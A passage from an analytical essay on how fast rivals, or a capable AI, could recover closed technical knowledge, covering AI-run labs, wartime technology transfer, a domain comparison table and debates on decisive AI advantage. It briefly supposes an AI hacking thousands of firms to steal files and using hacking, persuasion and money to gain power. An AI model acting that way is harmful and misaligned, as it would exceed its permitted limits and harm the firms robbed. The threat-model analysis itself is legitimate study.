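| Carbon–nitrogen reaction | 10,080 reactions | 3 months | Average yield up from 16.6 to 25.2 percent |
| New carbon–carbon reaction | 384, then 96, then 7 | 31 days | 6 of the last 7 worked |

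The companies that reported these results sell the models or the laboratories, and independent teams had not yet reproduced the two chemistry results. The products of the new carbon–carbon reaction do seem unusual, as *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of them don't appear in two large commercial catalogues of molecules.

These tasks were well suited to experiment because each trial used a tiny amount of material, gave a measurable result quickly and could fail without much harm. The same is true of some work in physics and materials science. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (Bauer, Whalen and colleagues, 2026), an agent planned and ran measurements on ultracold devices for up to six days. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes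 a system that made and tested 120 samples of a light-emitting material in 12 hours, within limits set by scientists.

The speed comes from expensive equipment. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) reports that its laboratory was running 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, the carbon–nitrogen project's 10,080 reactions would take about six days, so most of the three months must have been spent choosing ideas, planning and checking. AI could shorten much of that work.

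It could do less for a chip factory. A wafer takes about three months to finish, so an engineer who needs finished chips gets about four rounds of results a year, compared with 180 or more in the cloning project. Running many wafers at once and doing trial runs of a few steps both help, but neither reliably catches a fault that appears only at the end. The engineers and algorithms in the Lam Research etching game also had a simulator, which a factory can use only for processes its engineers already understand well.

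### Taking things apart, buying and stealing

Reverse engineering suits products whose performance depends on their shape, but it works badly when the secret is how the product is made, as with the polishing of ASML's mirrors. In 1944 three American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Stalin ordered a copy in 1945, and the Tu-4 flew in May 1947. Soviet engineers had complete aircraft and a whole industry to help them, but they still had to rework many parts because Soviet mills rolled metal to metric thicknesses.

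Buying the knowledge is often faster when the owner is willing to sell. South Korea began building its first large steelworks at Pohang in 1970 and was making steel in 1973, because Japanese steelmakers supplied the technology and trained the staff. But owners are least willing to sell their newest technology, which someone trying to overtake every rival would need most, and governments can forbid the sale. Hiring is harder to prevent, since engineers can change employers even if they can't take documents with them.

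Stolen technical knowledge may take years to use. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet test came in 1949, and the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved only a year or two. Much of those four years went into obtaining uranium and building reactors. CXMT likewise took seven years to mass-produce memory after Samsung's recipe left the company.

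An AI that was good at breaking into computers might steal files from thousands of firms at once. This is probably the quickest way for a model to obtain large amounts of closed knowledge, but it would get only what firms had written down.

### German industry after 1945

The closest historical test of such a theft was the Allied occupation of Germany, when Allied teams could enter almost any factory. *Taking Nazi technology* (O'Reagan, 2019) compares the occupying powers' efforts. According to the bookseller Woodslane, investigators copied patent applications, production data and scientific journals, and questioned, hired or sometimes kidnapped hundreds of scientists and engineers. Physics Today's *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* quotes O'Reagan calling it "the largest-scale technology transfer program in history".

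The American programmes gained little for the effort they took. O'Reagan's chapter on them has "High Hopes, Narrow Gains" in its title, and Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019) also calls the haul fairly limited. American teams microfilmed documents in bulk, and the Commerce Department offered copies to any firm that wanted them. But O'Reagan found that documents were often not enough without know-how, the practical experience of people who had run a process. Firms and officials came to bargain over know-how separately, which also influenced intellectual property law.

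Some German technologies could be copied with little help from German staff. Jack Mullin, an American army officer, brought home two German tape recorders and some tape, and the company Ampex was selling its own version by 1948. Engineers could take apart and test a complete recorder, and the United States already had a capable electronics industry.

Rockets and jet engines depended more on people. The US Army took Wernher von Braun's rocket team as well as its documents and missile parts. France hired a group of former BMW engineers, who designed the ATAR engine that later powered French fighters. O'Reagan points out in *Stealing Nazi Science* that Operation Paperclip, which brought von Braun's team and many others to the United States, was only a small part of the effort to acquire German technology. The occupying powers pursued different strategies because their situations in 1945 differed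 so much.

Even documents, parts and people together weren't always enough. The Soviet Union had all three when it copied the V-2 rocket. Boris Chertok, an engineer on the project, recalled that the Germans had used 86 kinds of steel, of which Soviet industry could match only 32. The copy first flew in 1948 and entered service in 1950.

Knowledge that transferred successfully could also turn out to be worth little. The US government used German documents and specialists to build plants in Missouri that made liquid fuel from coal. The plants worked, but oil was cheaper, and they closed in 1953.

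The German case is an imperfect guide to what an AI could do with stolen files. American firms were already ahead in many industries, so their narrow gains may only mean they had little to learn. The teams also collected more paper than they could translate and index, a problem a language model would largely solve. But the Allies could question the people who had written the documents, which a thief usually can't. Malone, in *Book Review*, thinks the history should add some nuance to current claims that intellectual property theft threatens national security.

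### Six domains compared

The table shows how much of the knowledge needed for each of six activities is open and how long a newcomer would probably take to recover the rest. Asterisks mark judgements. Each unmarked cell describes a single country or company and shows how long human teams took.

| Domain | Share of knowledge that is open | Main route of recovery | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
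| Chips | Small* | Hiring, theft and experiment | 7 years for CXMT's memory, with a copied recipe |
| Bulk chemicals | Most* | Buying a complete plant* | 2 to 5 years, mainly construction* |
| Jet engines | Less than half* | Hiring and experiment* | Over 20 years for China's WS-10 fighter engine |
| Nuclear energy | Most of the physics, less of the manufacturing* | Buying, with training | 22 years in South Korea, from a technology agreement to its first export order |
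| Software and cyber operations | Most* | Experiment on the target or a copy of it* | Hours to months* |
| Persuasion | Nearly all* | Experiment on audiences* | Weeks* |

Textbooks describe how to make ammonia, a typical bulk chemical, and several engineering firms sell complete plants with the catalyst and a performance guarantee. Jet engines are harder to make because their turbine blades work in gas hotter than the metal's melting point, and manufacturers keep the casting and coating methods secret. Nuclear reactor physics has been largely public since a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva, but a country that wants to build its own reactors also needs to learn to make large components to very high standards.

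Software needs the fewest physical trials, since a program can run in seconds and an attacker can often download the program the target uses. Attacks on machinery are an exception. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, required detailed knowledge of one plant, and its makers reportedly tested it on similar centrifuges.

Persuasion relies mainly on language and psychology, which public text covers well. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, given a few personal facts about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Winning an election or gaining an ally is much harder than winning a short online debate, though, and non-public knowledge about particular people would probably help with those harder tasks.

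AI would shorten some of these delays more than others. If thinking takes up a share f of a project and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the whole project goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. If half of CXMT's seven years had been thinking, making that half 100 times faster would have cut the total to about three and a half years. Nobody has measured f for a real chip process. The formula also leaves out the possibility that AI would reduce the number of physical trials.

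### Who disputes what

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that no central planner can gather the knowledge an economy runs on, because that knowledge consists largely of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living from the spare space on half-empty cargo ships. This supports the claim that a corpus collected last year lacks much of what people need to know today. But an AI doesn't have to plan an economy to become powerful. It could use prices as any firm does, or run many copies that each learn the circumstances of one place.

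The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson thought capable minds depend mostly on a large stock of accumulated content, which many firms would build and share, so one small project was unlikely to overtake the world. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter more, because an AI that had them could rapidly improve itself. He also wrote that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

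Language models have partly supported both sides. They needed trillions of tokens of human text, as Hanson would expect, but a single general training method absorbed content from nearly every field, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any human games and after three days beat an earlier champion program 100 games to none. Hanson replied that this was weak evidence about AI with broad abilities. AlphaGo Zero played itself nearly five million times in those three days, and a turbine maker can't test engines anywhere near that quickly.

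The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a fast enough improvement in AI could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He noted that a machine that learned to read well could quickly absorb centuries of human knowledge from the internet. Language models have now done much of this reading, so any comparable jump would have to come from text that isn't public or from experiments. Bostrom could reply that an AI able to hack, persuade and earn money could obtain both. That reply is strong for knowledge that someone can sell or steal, but weaker for knowledge that nobody knew they had, such as the role of the impurity in Fogbank.

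Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between the two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, and lists limits such as slow experiments, missing data and human institutions. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly by designing better experiments. The cloning result fits this view, since GPT-5 made rapid progress but the bacteria still took time to grow. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage could accept Amodei's limits and still argue that a tenfold speed-up is enough if no rival has it.

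The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most effects of AI to arrive slowly, even where secrecy is not an obstacle. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society adopts new technologies slowly and unevenly. They distinguish the invention of a method, its use in a product and its spread through society. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and law firms' adoption of that tool. Narayanan adds in *AI as Normal Technology* that tests of models can't show whether products are useful.

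*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* argues that past technological revolutions may be a poor guide. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brains, and it isn't clear what work they would move to if machines took over that too. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence also concerns whole economies, where thousands of firms have to retrain staff and rebuild their routines, so it is weaker evidence about a single government using a capable model in its own laboratories and factories.
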